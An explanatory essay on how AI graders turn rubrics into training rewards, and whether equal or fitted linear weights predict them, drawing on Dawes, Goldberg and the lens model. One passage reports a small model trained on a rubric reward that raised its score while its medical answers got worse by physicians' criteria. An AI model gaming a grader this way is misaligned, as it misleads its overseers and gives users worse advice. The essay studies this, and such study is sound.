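# Whether simple linear rules can predict the AI graders used as training reward

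## Rubrics, AI graders and the question of weights

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The second stage is further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and an update makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can supply the reward by checking the final number or running some tests. No program can check a reply to a worried parent, so for work of that kind developers increasingly have another AI model score the answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with points. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an examiner's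 unspoken sense of quality into standards that other examiners can apply.

An AI grader is any model whose score serves as the reward. Some graders are LLM judges, ordinary language models that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. Others are reward models, which a developer has trained to give an answer a single number. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that this training typically uses comparisons between answers to the same question. The two categories now overlap. For general tasks, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) with a "generative reward model", a grader that is a language model, and gave each prompt its own rubric. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company stopped using single-number reward models on hard-to-check tasks, and the model being trained also acts as the grader.

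A rubric with ten criteria has to produce a single score, which depends on how much each criterion counts. If a few weights describe the result, people can predict what a grader will reward and therefore what training will favour. Work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in the 1970s gives some reason to hope that simple weights will be enough. He showed that adding up a few well-chosen pieces of information with equal weights often predicts an outcome, such as a student's later grades, about as well as using weights fitted to data.

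### From an answer to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the whole loop. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts with reference answers and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each, with 7.5 criteria on average. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 as a cautious start. The rubric awards five points each for applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq, four for explaining why the first correction should be partial, three each for showing the calculation and using the patient's data accurately, and two for interpreting the base deficit, a measure of the excess acid. It deducts one point for ignoring the risk of overcorrection.

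The model under training, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, then writes 16 answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer one number. The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training then makes answers above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

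The model learns only from differences in reward within the group. *RePO* (2025) points out that the signal vanishes if all the answers receive the same reward. The same is true of a single criterion in a sum. If all 16 answers apply the bicarbonate formula correctly, the five points raise every reward equally, and the subtraction removes them. A criterion therefore has a stated weight, which is the importance or points the rubric assigns to it, and an effective weight, which is how much it moves the final score or ranking. Here the stated weight is five and the effective weight for this group is zero.

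### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues tried two routes from rubric to reward. In explicit aggregation the judge marks each criterion separately, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and a formula adds the marks:

reward = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each m is the mark for one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The division keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or total points. People choose the weights. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with values they set by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a "pitfall", which gives an answer credit for avoiding a common mistake.

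Other rubrics give mistakes negative weights. The denominator then counts only the positive points, so a flawless answer scores 1. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives an example. Two criteria with weights of 10 and 5 receive marks of 4 and 2, which makes 50 units out of a possible 60. An undesirable feature with a weight of −10 receives a mark of 3, which subtracts 30. That leaves 20 of 60, or 33.3 out of 100. Totals under this scheme can fall below zero. The formulas in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) and in *Autorubric* (2026), by Rao and Callison-Burch, replace negative totals with zero, so a poor answer and a disastrous one can receive the same score.

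In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, and returns one overall rating without using a set formula. Gunjal and colleagues instruct the judge to "consider all rubrics holistically" and give a whole number from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to lie between 0 and 1. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and this version gave Gunjal and colleagues their strongest results overall. But for Chen and colleagues, much of a rubric's appeal is that it separates qualities that a single score merges. The overall rating merges them again, and it doesn't show any weights the judge applied.

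A small example shows how the routes can lead to different results. Gunjal and colleagues also tested one fixed rubric for every prompt, which gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. The example applies these criteria to four answers to the bicarbonate question. The first is sound but long-winded. The second is tidy and confident but recommends all 780 mEq at once. The third gives only the right dose, in a single line. The fourth does well on all four criteria. The marks and ratings below are invented, and the unequal weights (5 for correct, 4 for complete, 1 for concise, 2 for useful) follow the scale on which GPT-4o had to assign points.

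| Answer | Correct | Complete | Concise | Useful | Explicit, equal weights | Explicit, weights 5, 4, 1, 2 | Implicit, rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-winded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 9 |
| Wrong dose | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 5 |
| One line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |

With equal weights, the long-winded answer and the answer with the wrong dose both score 0.75. That is the group's average, so GRPO would not make either answer more or less likely. With unequal weights the average is still 0.75, but training now favours the long-winded answer and discourages the one with the wrong dose. The correct one-line answer still scores lowest. In this made-up case, only the implicit judge ranks the answer with the wrong dose last.

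### Estimating a grader's weights from its scores

The weights of an implicit judge are hidden, but its ratings give evidence about them. In the table, the long-winded answer differs from the good one only in concision and is rated one point lower. The answer with the wrong dose differs only in correctness and is rated five points lower. The one-line answer lacks both completeness and usefulness and is rated three points lower. A weighted sum fits all of these ratings exactly. It also predicts a rating for an answer the judge has not yet rated: a complete, useful answer that is both wrong and long-winded should get 10 − 5 − 1 = 4. A rating of 4 would be consistent with the sum. A rating of 2 would mean that long-windedness lowers the rating more in a wrong answer than in a right one, which no fixed set of weights can reproduce.

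When there are hundreds of answers and the ratings are noisy, researchers use regression to find the weights that bring the predicted scores closest to the observed ones. The result is a linear rule that multiplies each criterion's mark by a weight and adds the results, usually with a constant. Each weight is the change in the predicted score when that criterion's mark rises by one unit and the other marks stay the same.

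Correlation and R-squared both measure how well such a rule predicts the scores. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. R-squared is the share of the variation in the scores that the rule accounts for, so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the rule does no better than guessing the average every time.

Marks on different scales also need to be standardised, which means subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one unit equals its typical spread. Otherwise "equal weights" means little, because a weight of 1 on a mark out of ten can count for far more than a weight of 1 on a yes-or-no mark.

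Rao and Callison-Burch used regression this way on 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions. Teaching assistants had graded the answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria, but the data did not include the points for each criterion. The regression recovered weights close to whole numbers, with an R-squared of at least 0.985 on three of the four questions. The graders almost certainly added up points, so the close fit is better evidence of how they totaled scores than of how they judged answers. The same R-squared would be much more surprising for an implicit judge, because nothing in that set-up makes the judge add up points.

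### Linear, equal and right

Three separate claims about a grader are easy to confuse: that it adds up scores on individual criteria, that it weights those criteria equally, and that its final grade is correct. The evidence for each is different.

Under explicit aggregation, a score is a weighted sum by construction, apart from any cut-off at zero or one, so a regression on the marks would only recover the chosen weights. The marks and their influence remain open questions. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark the reports of three AI research tools on 931 criteria, using the same formula and weights. OpenAI's tool scored 0.62 with Claude and 0.77 with Gemini, although both judges put the three tools in the same order. The judges agreed on 78.5% of individual marks. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, likewise found a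 substantial spread in scores when they trained a model on rubric rewards and changed only the judge, among five.

Marks for different criteria can also affect one another. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* puts all of a task's criteria into one request so that the judge has the full context, but a favourable overall impression may then influence every mark, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Autorubric* uses a separate request for each criterion to reduce it. Some graders replace the yes-or-no mark with the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the gap between a met and an unmet criterion can then differ from one criterion to the next, so equal stated weights yield unequal gains even when the marks are correct.

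For an implicit judge, by contrast, linearity has to be tested, and finding it would not show whether the weights are equal. A grader could give correctness a weight of 0.97 and completeness, concision and usefulness 0.01 each. A regression on its scores would reach an R-squared of 1 because the grader is perfectly linear, even though the last three criteria hardly affect the result.

Equal weights can predict a grader's score fairly well even when the grader's own weights are unequal, but they do much worse when one criterion has almost all the weight. Suppose that half of all answers meet each of the four criteria, and that meeting one criterion doesn't change the chance of meeting another. An equal-weight sum then has a correlation of 0.88 with the grader that uses weights of 5, 4, 1 and 2, but only 0.52 with the grader that puts almost all its weight on correctness. Fitted weights would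 give a correlation of 1 in both cases. Both equal-weight correlations would be higher if good answers tended to meet all the criteria at once. A correlation of 0.88 summarizes many answers, and equal weights can still fail on individual ones, as in the tie in the table, where they give a long-winded answer the same score as one with a wrong dose.

A score that is an exact weighted sum of the criteria may still not be right. Under the original bicarbonate rubric, which has seven criteria, an answer that recommends the full 780 mEq could still earn five points for the formula, three for the patient's data and two for the base deficit, and lose one for ignoring overcorrection. It would get 9 of 22 points, or 0.41, for a dose that the reference answer warns against. The hand-set training weights would lower the score only slightly, to about 0.38.

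Training can widen the gap. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with a weighted-sum reward. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of detailed criteria that the training rewarded, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written and the training never used. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. An AI judge, not a clinician, scored both sets of criteria, but two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

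A score can also be right without being linear. For example, a grader might give zero to any answer containing a dangerous dose and add up points for all other answers. No fixed set of weights reproduces that grader, and a physician might well prefer it.

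## What Dawes found about experts and equal weights

Psychologists were comparing experts with weighted sums long before AI graders existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as how patients would respond to treatment. Dawes (1972) reports in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that the formula predicted at least as well as the clinicians in every study.

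Formulas of this kind need recorded outcomes, which are often unavailable. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed fitting the weights to the clinician's judgments instead. The clinician gives a verdict on each patient based on a set of cues, which are pieces of information such as test scores. Regression then estimates each cue's weight from the verdicts, just as it can estimate a criterion's weight from an AI grader's scores. The resulting weighted sum is a model of the judge. Hoffman called it "paramorphic" because it can reproduce the verdicts even if the clinician's thinking is nothing like addition.

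Hoffman also warned that regression weights are easy to misread when cues are correlated. Suppose a clinician's verdicts have a correlation of 0.40 with one cue and zero with another, while the two cues have a correlation of 0.71 with each other. Regression gives the cues weights of 0.80 and −0.57. Hoffman pointed out that the arithmetic would be the same if the clinician had never seen the second cue. He therefore multiplied each regression weight by that cue's correlation with the verdicts and divided the result by R-squared. These "relative weights" always add to 1, and in the example they are 1 and 0. Anyone who estimates an AI grader's weights faces the same problem, because good answers tend to meet many criteria at once.

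A model of the judge might even be more accurate than the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reasoned that clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days. A formula fitted to their judgments applies their policy without these lapses. It also leaves out any valid insight that a sum can't express, so only a test could show whether the formula was more accurate overall.

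Goldberg used the records of 861 psychiatric patients who had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated each patient's scores from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg compared their ratings with the hospitals' diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis. He also built a linear model of each psychologist's ratings. Clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than the separate scores, so the task seemed poorly suited to models that add up the scores. But 86% of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. When he built the models from about 86 patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still predicted better.

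The gain was small. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings did better than either, at 0.35. Modelling that average didn't improve on it (0.33), presumably because averaging had already cancelled most of the lapses.

### Five comparisons

Dawes at first shared the view that a model of the judge works by distilling the judge's expertise. If so, the judge's weights should beat weights chosen without any expertise. He asked a research assistant to test this. For each task, the assistant coded every cue so that a higher value should mean a higher outcome, then drew random weights from a bell curve 10,000 times, ignoring any minus signs. Dawes told his audiences in 1972 "I was wrong," because the judges' weights had not beaten the random ones.

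Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparisons in 1974, and Dawes presented them again to a wider readership in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An "improper" model is a linear rule whose weights are not chosen to best fit the outcome. The numbers below are correlations with the outcome. For fitted weights, they are correlations on cases the regression had not used. The last column gives the highest correlation that any linear rule could reach on the full data.

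| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random positive weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
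| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The psychosis task comes from Goldberg. For the Illinois grades, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten cues, including aptitude tests, college grades and peer ratings of extroversion. Another 41 students at the University of Oregon then made predictions for the same 90 people. The faculty ratings are of students already admitted to Oregon's psychology department. The admissions committee served as the judges, and the cues were the students' Graduate Record Examination (GRE) scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college.

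In the ellipse task, experimenters gave each drawn ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for its size, eccentricity and greyness. Judges estimated the value and learned the answer after each attempt. Dawes lists 0.84 as the judges' average, but Goldberg describes it as one participant's score.

Equal weights beat the judges and the models of the judges on every line. Random weights beat the judges on four lines, tied with them on the ellipses, and beat the models of the judges on three lines. The experts' weights therefore added little beyond knowing whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum", meaning that weights some way from the best ones predict almost as well. Equal weights are bound to beat the average random set because they amount to the average of all the random rules.

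The table's five lines provide less evidence than they appear to. The two Illinois lines use the same students, cues and grades, so together they count as only one test of equal weights. The committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 Oregon students, because the committee's rating scale had changed from year to year.

Regression also clearly beat equal weights on psychosis and neurosis, with 0.46 against 0.34, accounting for almost twice as much of the variation. It had far more data there, with 78 patients per cue compared with nine students per cue at Illinois. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The Oregon ratings fit this rule less well. Half of that sample provided about 18 students per cue and fitted weights still did worse, though so few students leave plenty of room for chance.

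Even the psychosis result doesn't show that the cues needed finely tuned weights. Goldberg also reports a formula that adds three of the 11 MMPI scores and subtracts two others. Its correlation with the diagnoses was 0.44, close to regression's 0.46. When all 11 scores were weighted equally, the correlation fell to 0.34, but much of that drop probably came from including scores that were of little use rather than from weighting the useful ones equally.

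### Predicting the judge's own ratings

All of these correlations measure how well a rule predicts an outcome, such as a student's later grades, not how well it predicts the judge's forecasts. A developer who wants to know what an AI grader will reward needs to know how well a rule predicts the grader's scores. An equal-weight rule could beat a judge at forecasting grades while often disagreeing with the judge's forecasts.

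Psychologists separate the two with the lens model equation, which relates a judge's accuracy to how the judge and the world each depend on the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write it as:

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Achievement is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear rule for predicting them. It measures how predictable the world is from a weighted sum of the cues.
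- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the best linear rule for predicting them. It measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge.
- G, called matching, is the correlation between the predictions of those two rules.
- C is the correlation between what the two rules leave over. It is positive when the judge knows something valid that the sums miss.

Goldberg's psychologists averaged 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C. The first product is 0.24 and the second about 0.05, which add up to about 0.29, close to the accuracy of 0.28 that he observed (the product of averages generally differs from the average of the products). A model of the judge is perfectly consistent and has no leftover part, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ, or 0.31.

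Karelaia and Hogarth collected such figures for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The linear fit to the judges, Rₛ, averaged 0.80, so linear rules reproduced much of what people decided across tasks with very different cues and outcomes. The other averages were 0.81 for matching, 0.05 for the nonlinear part C, and 0.55 for achievement.

A fit of 0.80 corresponds to an R-squared of 0.64, so it leaves 36% of the variation in the judgments unexplained. Some of that may be inconsistency, and the rest may come from a policy that isn't a sum or from information the researcher didn't record. To measure the inconsistency, a researcher needs the same judge to rate the same cases twice. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.64, then even someone who knew the judge's policy perfectly could reach a correlation of only √0.64, or 0.80, with either set, so a linear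 fit of 0.80 would be as good as any fit could be. If the judge gave identical ratings each time, all of the unexplained 36% would come from the other two sources. Goldberg, drawing on ten years of research, reports that linear rules generally predict clinicians about as well as the clinicians' own reliability allows. This check is easy to run on an LLM judge, which can score the same answer many times.

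The averages may make linear rules look better than they are, for two reasons. Regression always finds some pattern in the sample it was fitted to, and in a quarter of the tasks each person made 25 judgments or fewer. With five cues and 25 random judgments, regression would "explain" about a fifth of the variation on average. The small value of C is partly an assumption, because Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the many experimental papers that didn't report it. A low C also doesn't show that the unexplained part of a judgment is noise, because a judge could consistently apply a nonlinear policy unrelated to the outcome.

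The linear fit of 0.80 also uses weights fitted to each judge, so it isn't evidence that the judges weighted the cues equally. Dawes, Goldberg, and Karelaia and Hogarth don't report a direct test of how well equal weights predict experts' own ratings, but the lens model allows an indirect estimate. In some of the 259 tasks, the true weights were equal, so the best linear rule for the outcome was an equal-weight sum. For those tasks, multiplying G by Rₛ gives the correlation between that sum and the judgments. This correlation averaged 0.75, compared with about 0.82 for weights fitted to the judges, which means equal weights explained roughly 56% of the variation in the judgments and fitted weights roughly 67%.

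However, these tasks favour equal weights. In 186 of the 259 tasks, people could learn as they went along, so some may have picked up equal weighting from the task. When each cue's true weight was larger than all the smaller weights combined, people matched the task less well and a linear rule fitted their judgments less well, at 0.74. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people may arrive with simple expectations that suit equal weights, but this does not show that experts weight cues equally by default.

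### What the cues must be like

Dawes and Corrigan advised that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at", and then to add them. Adding works only under certain conditions, which an expert usually has to supply.

The cues have to be relevant. Dawes cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. Dawes concludes that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. Explicit aggregation also leaves the combining to a formula. But AI graders may not share people's weakness at combining information, since implicit aggregation worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

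Each cue also needs the right sign. A physician once challenged Dawes to predict how well he and his wife got along, and Dawes's formula was the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. Among 42 couples in Missouri, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love at least as often as they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more. In a later Oregon sample of 27, the difference correlated 0.40 with ratings of happiness. The formula needs no fitted weights, but it would fail completely if a sign were wrong.

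Cues, like the marks on a rubric, need a common scale before they are added. Dawes compares an applicant who has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so grades barely affect the totals. If test scores typically vary by 70 points and grade averages by 0.2, the first applicant leads by one typical spread on the test and trails by two on grades, so an equal-weight rule ranks the second higher.

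The remaining condition is that each cue must be conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher value on it predicts a higher outcome whatever the values of the other cues. The relationship doesn't have to be a straight line, and a cue that doesn't meet the condition at first can be recoded. In the bicarbonate question, the number of milliequivalents is a poor cue because a dose can be too small or too large. Giving a mark for recommending about the right dose fixes the problem, and rubric writers routinely recode cues this way. A cue that helps in some cases and hurts in others is harder to fix, because a single weight can't be both positive and negative.

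The ellipses show how far a sum can go when this condition holds. Their true value depended on products, so the effect of size varied with greyness and eccentricity, but more of any feature always raised the value. Suppose each feature takes whole-number values from 1 to 6, and write a, b and c for how far the three features lie from their average of 3.5. The formula ij + jk + ik then becomes

36.75 + 7(a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ac)

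The middle term is an equal-weight sum. If every combination of features occurs equally often, that sum accounts for 94% of the variation and the products account for the other 6%. The correlation between the sum and the true value is therefore 0.97, the figure in Dawes's table. Equal weights were also the natural choice for this task because the formula treats the three features alike.

The same tolerance makes a good linear fit weak evidence about how a judge thinks. Suppose a college admits only applicants who pass both of two tests, half of all applicants pass each one, and the two results are unrelated. The number of passes has a correlation of 0.82 with the college's decisions, even though the college never adds up passes and rejects everyone with only one. Measurement error blurs such sharp boundaries, which makes a sum fit the underlying pattern even better. Dawes thought linear rules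 were valuable for making decisions but called them "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data.

Equal weights are also useful when there is no measured outcome to fit. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and each side in the dispute that followed backed particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on those criteria, which were stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones, and the city adopted the resulting choice. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet on these criteria, and any set of weights would have picked one of the eight. Asking policymakers about the goals and experts about the bullets may have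 helped Denver more than the equal weights did.

### Objections and replies

Studies that compare experts with formulas usually limit both to the same numerical cues. A clinician who meets the patient may notice something that isn't in the test scores, and Dawes acknowledged in 1972 that the studies leave such information out. Karelaia and Hogarth found signs that it matters. The nonlinear part C averaged 0.13 when people had to find or infer the cues themselves, and 0.03 when researchers supplied them. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. An LLM judge that reads a whole answer has the same advantage over a formula that uses only the marks on a rubric.

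William Remus and Lee Jenicke objected in 1978 to judging predictions by correlation, arguing that it ignores how much harm different mistakes do, such as rejecting a good student or misdiagnosing a patient. Dawes replied that most choices involve picking the best from a set, which depends on ranking the options well, and that his critics hadn't proposed specific values for those harms. His reply works well for admissions but is less convincing where one rare mistake does far more harm than the others, because a rule can rank most cases well and still get that one wrong.

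A dean dismissed the formula's correlation of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee, by saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation, as the formula did, is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the remaining 84% to be predictable.

Averages could also hide a few outstanding judges. In Goldberg's data, five of the 29 psychologists beat equal weights, though none beat the fitted rule. None of the Illinois judges beat equal weights. Dawes's critics often answered that better experts would have done better, but he wrote that in 25 years the critics had failed to produce such experts.

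Robert Libby's study of bank loan officers came closest to a counterexample. In 1976 he asked 43 officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average and the models of the officers 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values. After he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. The reanalysis is a fair defence of models of judges, but it also shows how much the models depend on well-coded cues. Goldberg chose the new scale after seeing Libby's result, and a less careful analyst would have concluded that the experts were better. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the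 firms correctly.

Later research supports the general pattern but makes it look less dramatic. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 52 tasks from 35 studies, excluding studies that gave the judges feedback. ("Bootstrapping" is the older name for replacing a judge with a model of the judge.) On average, the models' correlation with the outcome was 0.07 higher than the judges'. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the advantage to 0.23 in a subset of 44 tasks. In ten of the 52 tasks, the models were no better than the judges. In one of them, five students who estimated IQ from inkblot tests beat their models by 0.19, but each model's ten weights were estimated from only 30 judgments.

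The advantage also varied with the kind of outcome. It was 0.08 for objective outcomes such as bankruptcy or temperature, 0.07 for test scores, and 0.03 for subjective outcomes such as faculty ratings or a physician's opinion. Kaufmann and Wittmann conclude that models of judges do especially well with objective outcomes. The difference is very uncertain, because only four tasks had subjective outcomes and the 95% confidence interval for those runs from −0.19 to 0.25. Subjective outcomes are the closest match for AI graders on hard-to-check tasks, where the usual standard is a person's opinion of the answer.

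## Why changing the weights often changes the ranking so little

Dawes attributed the success of random and equal weights to a flat maximum. Simple algebra shows when and why the maximum is flat.

### The correlation between two weighted sums

Take two rules that score the same answers on the same k criteria. The first uses weights w₁ to wₖ, the second uses v₁ to vₖ, and both use standardised marks. Multiplying one sum by the other produces k² products, one for each pairing of a term from the first rule with a term from the second. Averaged over all the answers, the product of the terms for criteria i and j is wᵢvⱼ times the correlation between those two criteria. Adding up these averages gives the covariance of the two scores. Its usual shorthand is w′Rv, where R is the table of correlations among the criteria. Pairing a rule with itself gives the variance of its score. A correlation is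 a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

correlation = w′Rv / √((w′Rw)(v′Rv))

No outcome appears in this formula. It measures how alike two rules are, and they can be very alike and both wrong.

Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, two rules that disagree about which criterion matters more. If X and Y each have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the covariance of the two rules is 2 + 2 from the matching terms plus (1 + 4)r from the cross terms, or 4 + 5r. Each rule's variance is 1 + 4 + 4r, so the correlation between them is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). That is 0.80 if the criteria are uncorrelated, 0.93 if r is 0.5 and 0.50 if r is −0.5.

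A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, and a cosine barely changes when the angle is near zero. A rule 10 degrees away from the best one has a correlation of 0.98 with it, and a rule 25 degrees away has 0.91. This insensitivity is called the flat maximum. If the scores follow bell curves, the share of pairs that two rules order differently is the angle between the rules divided by 180 degrees. Dawes's two rules are 37 degrees apart when X and Y are uncorrelated, so they order about one pair in five differently.

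### Equal weights against unequal ones

When the criteria are uncorrelated, all the cross pairs vanish. The correlation between an equal-weight sum and any other weighted sum is then the average weight divided by the square root of the average squared weight, which simplifies to

correlation = 1 / √(1 + CV²)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* (Rozeboom, 1979) gives the squared version of this result. Weights of 5, 3, 3 and 1 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so CV is 0.47 and the correlation with the equally weighted score is 0.90. Weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a correlation of only 0.64.

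When the criteria are positively correlated, an answer that does well on one tends to do well on the others, so moving weight between them changes the ranking less. If every pair of criteria has the same correlation r, the formula still holds with CV² multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 + (k − 1)r). The table shows the correlation between an equal-weight sum of four criteria and each of three other sums.

| Weights | r = −0.2 | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
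|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 3, 1 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The bottom row is the worst case without negative weights, where one criterion gets all the weight. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out this lower limit in 1975. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives it as (1 + (k − 1)r)/k for the squared correlation.

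Adding more criteria makes the choice of weights matter less only if the criteria are correlated. With 20 criteria that all correlate at 0.3, a score using the repeating weights 5, 3, 3 and 1 has a correlation of 0.99 with an equally weighted score. With 20 uncorrelated criteria, the correlation stays at 0.90. Samuel Wilks proved a general result of this kind in 1938, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. Wainer (1976) summarises it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*: virtually any weights yield the same prediction if there are enough positively correlated variables. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes that selectors who work down a ranked list need not worry about weights, because the order hardly changes.

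Rozeboom shows that an average correlation can hide an exception. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria about accuracy and ten about style. Criteria within each group correlate at 0.4, and the two groups are unrelated. If half the criteria in each group have a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of 1, the weighted score correlates at 0.98 with the equally weighted score. If all the accuracy criteria have a weight of 3 and all the style criteria a weight of 1, the correlation falls to 0.89, because the same weights now favour one group over the other. Many disagreements about what makes a good answer are probably also about which group of criteria should get more weight.

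### Wainer's theorem and its critics

Wainer made the boldest case for equal weights. If cues are uncorrelated and standardised, a rule that uses a weight of a instead of the correct weight β explains less of the variation in the outcome, by (β − a)². Using 0.8 instead of 0.9 therefore loses only 1% of the variation. Wainer then assumed that the correct weights were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and that a rule used 0.5 for all of them. Under his "equal weights theorem", the expected loss is below k/96, where k is the number of cues, or about 2% for two cues. He concluded that prediction rarely requires unequal weights. The psychologist Bert Green, whose unpublished work Wainer had drawn on, warned him against this "extreme stance".

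Wainer averages over an interval half a unit wide but doesn't divide by that width. The correct expected loss is k/48, twice his figure. Rozeboom cites J. E. Laughlin's 1978 correction to the theorem and also objects that Wainer's assumptions can hold for three cues at most. The squared weights of uncorrelated cues add up to the share of the outcome that the cues explain, which can't exceed 1. With four cues whose weights vary around an average of 0.5, the sum would be more than 1.

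The theorem also measures the loss against all the variation in the outcome, so the loss looks small when the cues explain little. In Wainer's case, equal weights lose about 8% of what the best weights can explain. If the correct weights are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, equal weights lose a quarter of it, although Wainer thought the result would be the same for any interval half a unit wide. He did advise dropping cues with very small weights, which would avoid some of this loss.

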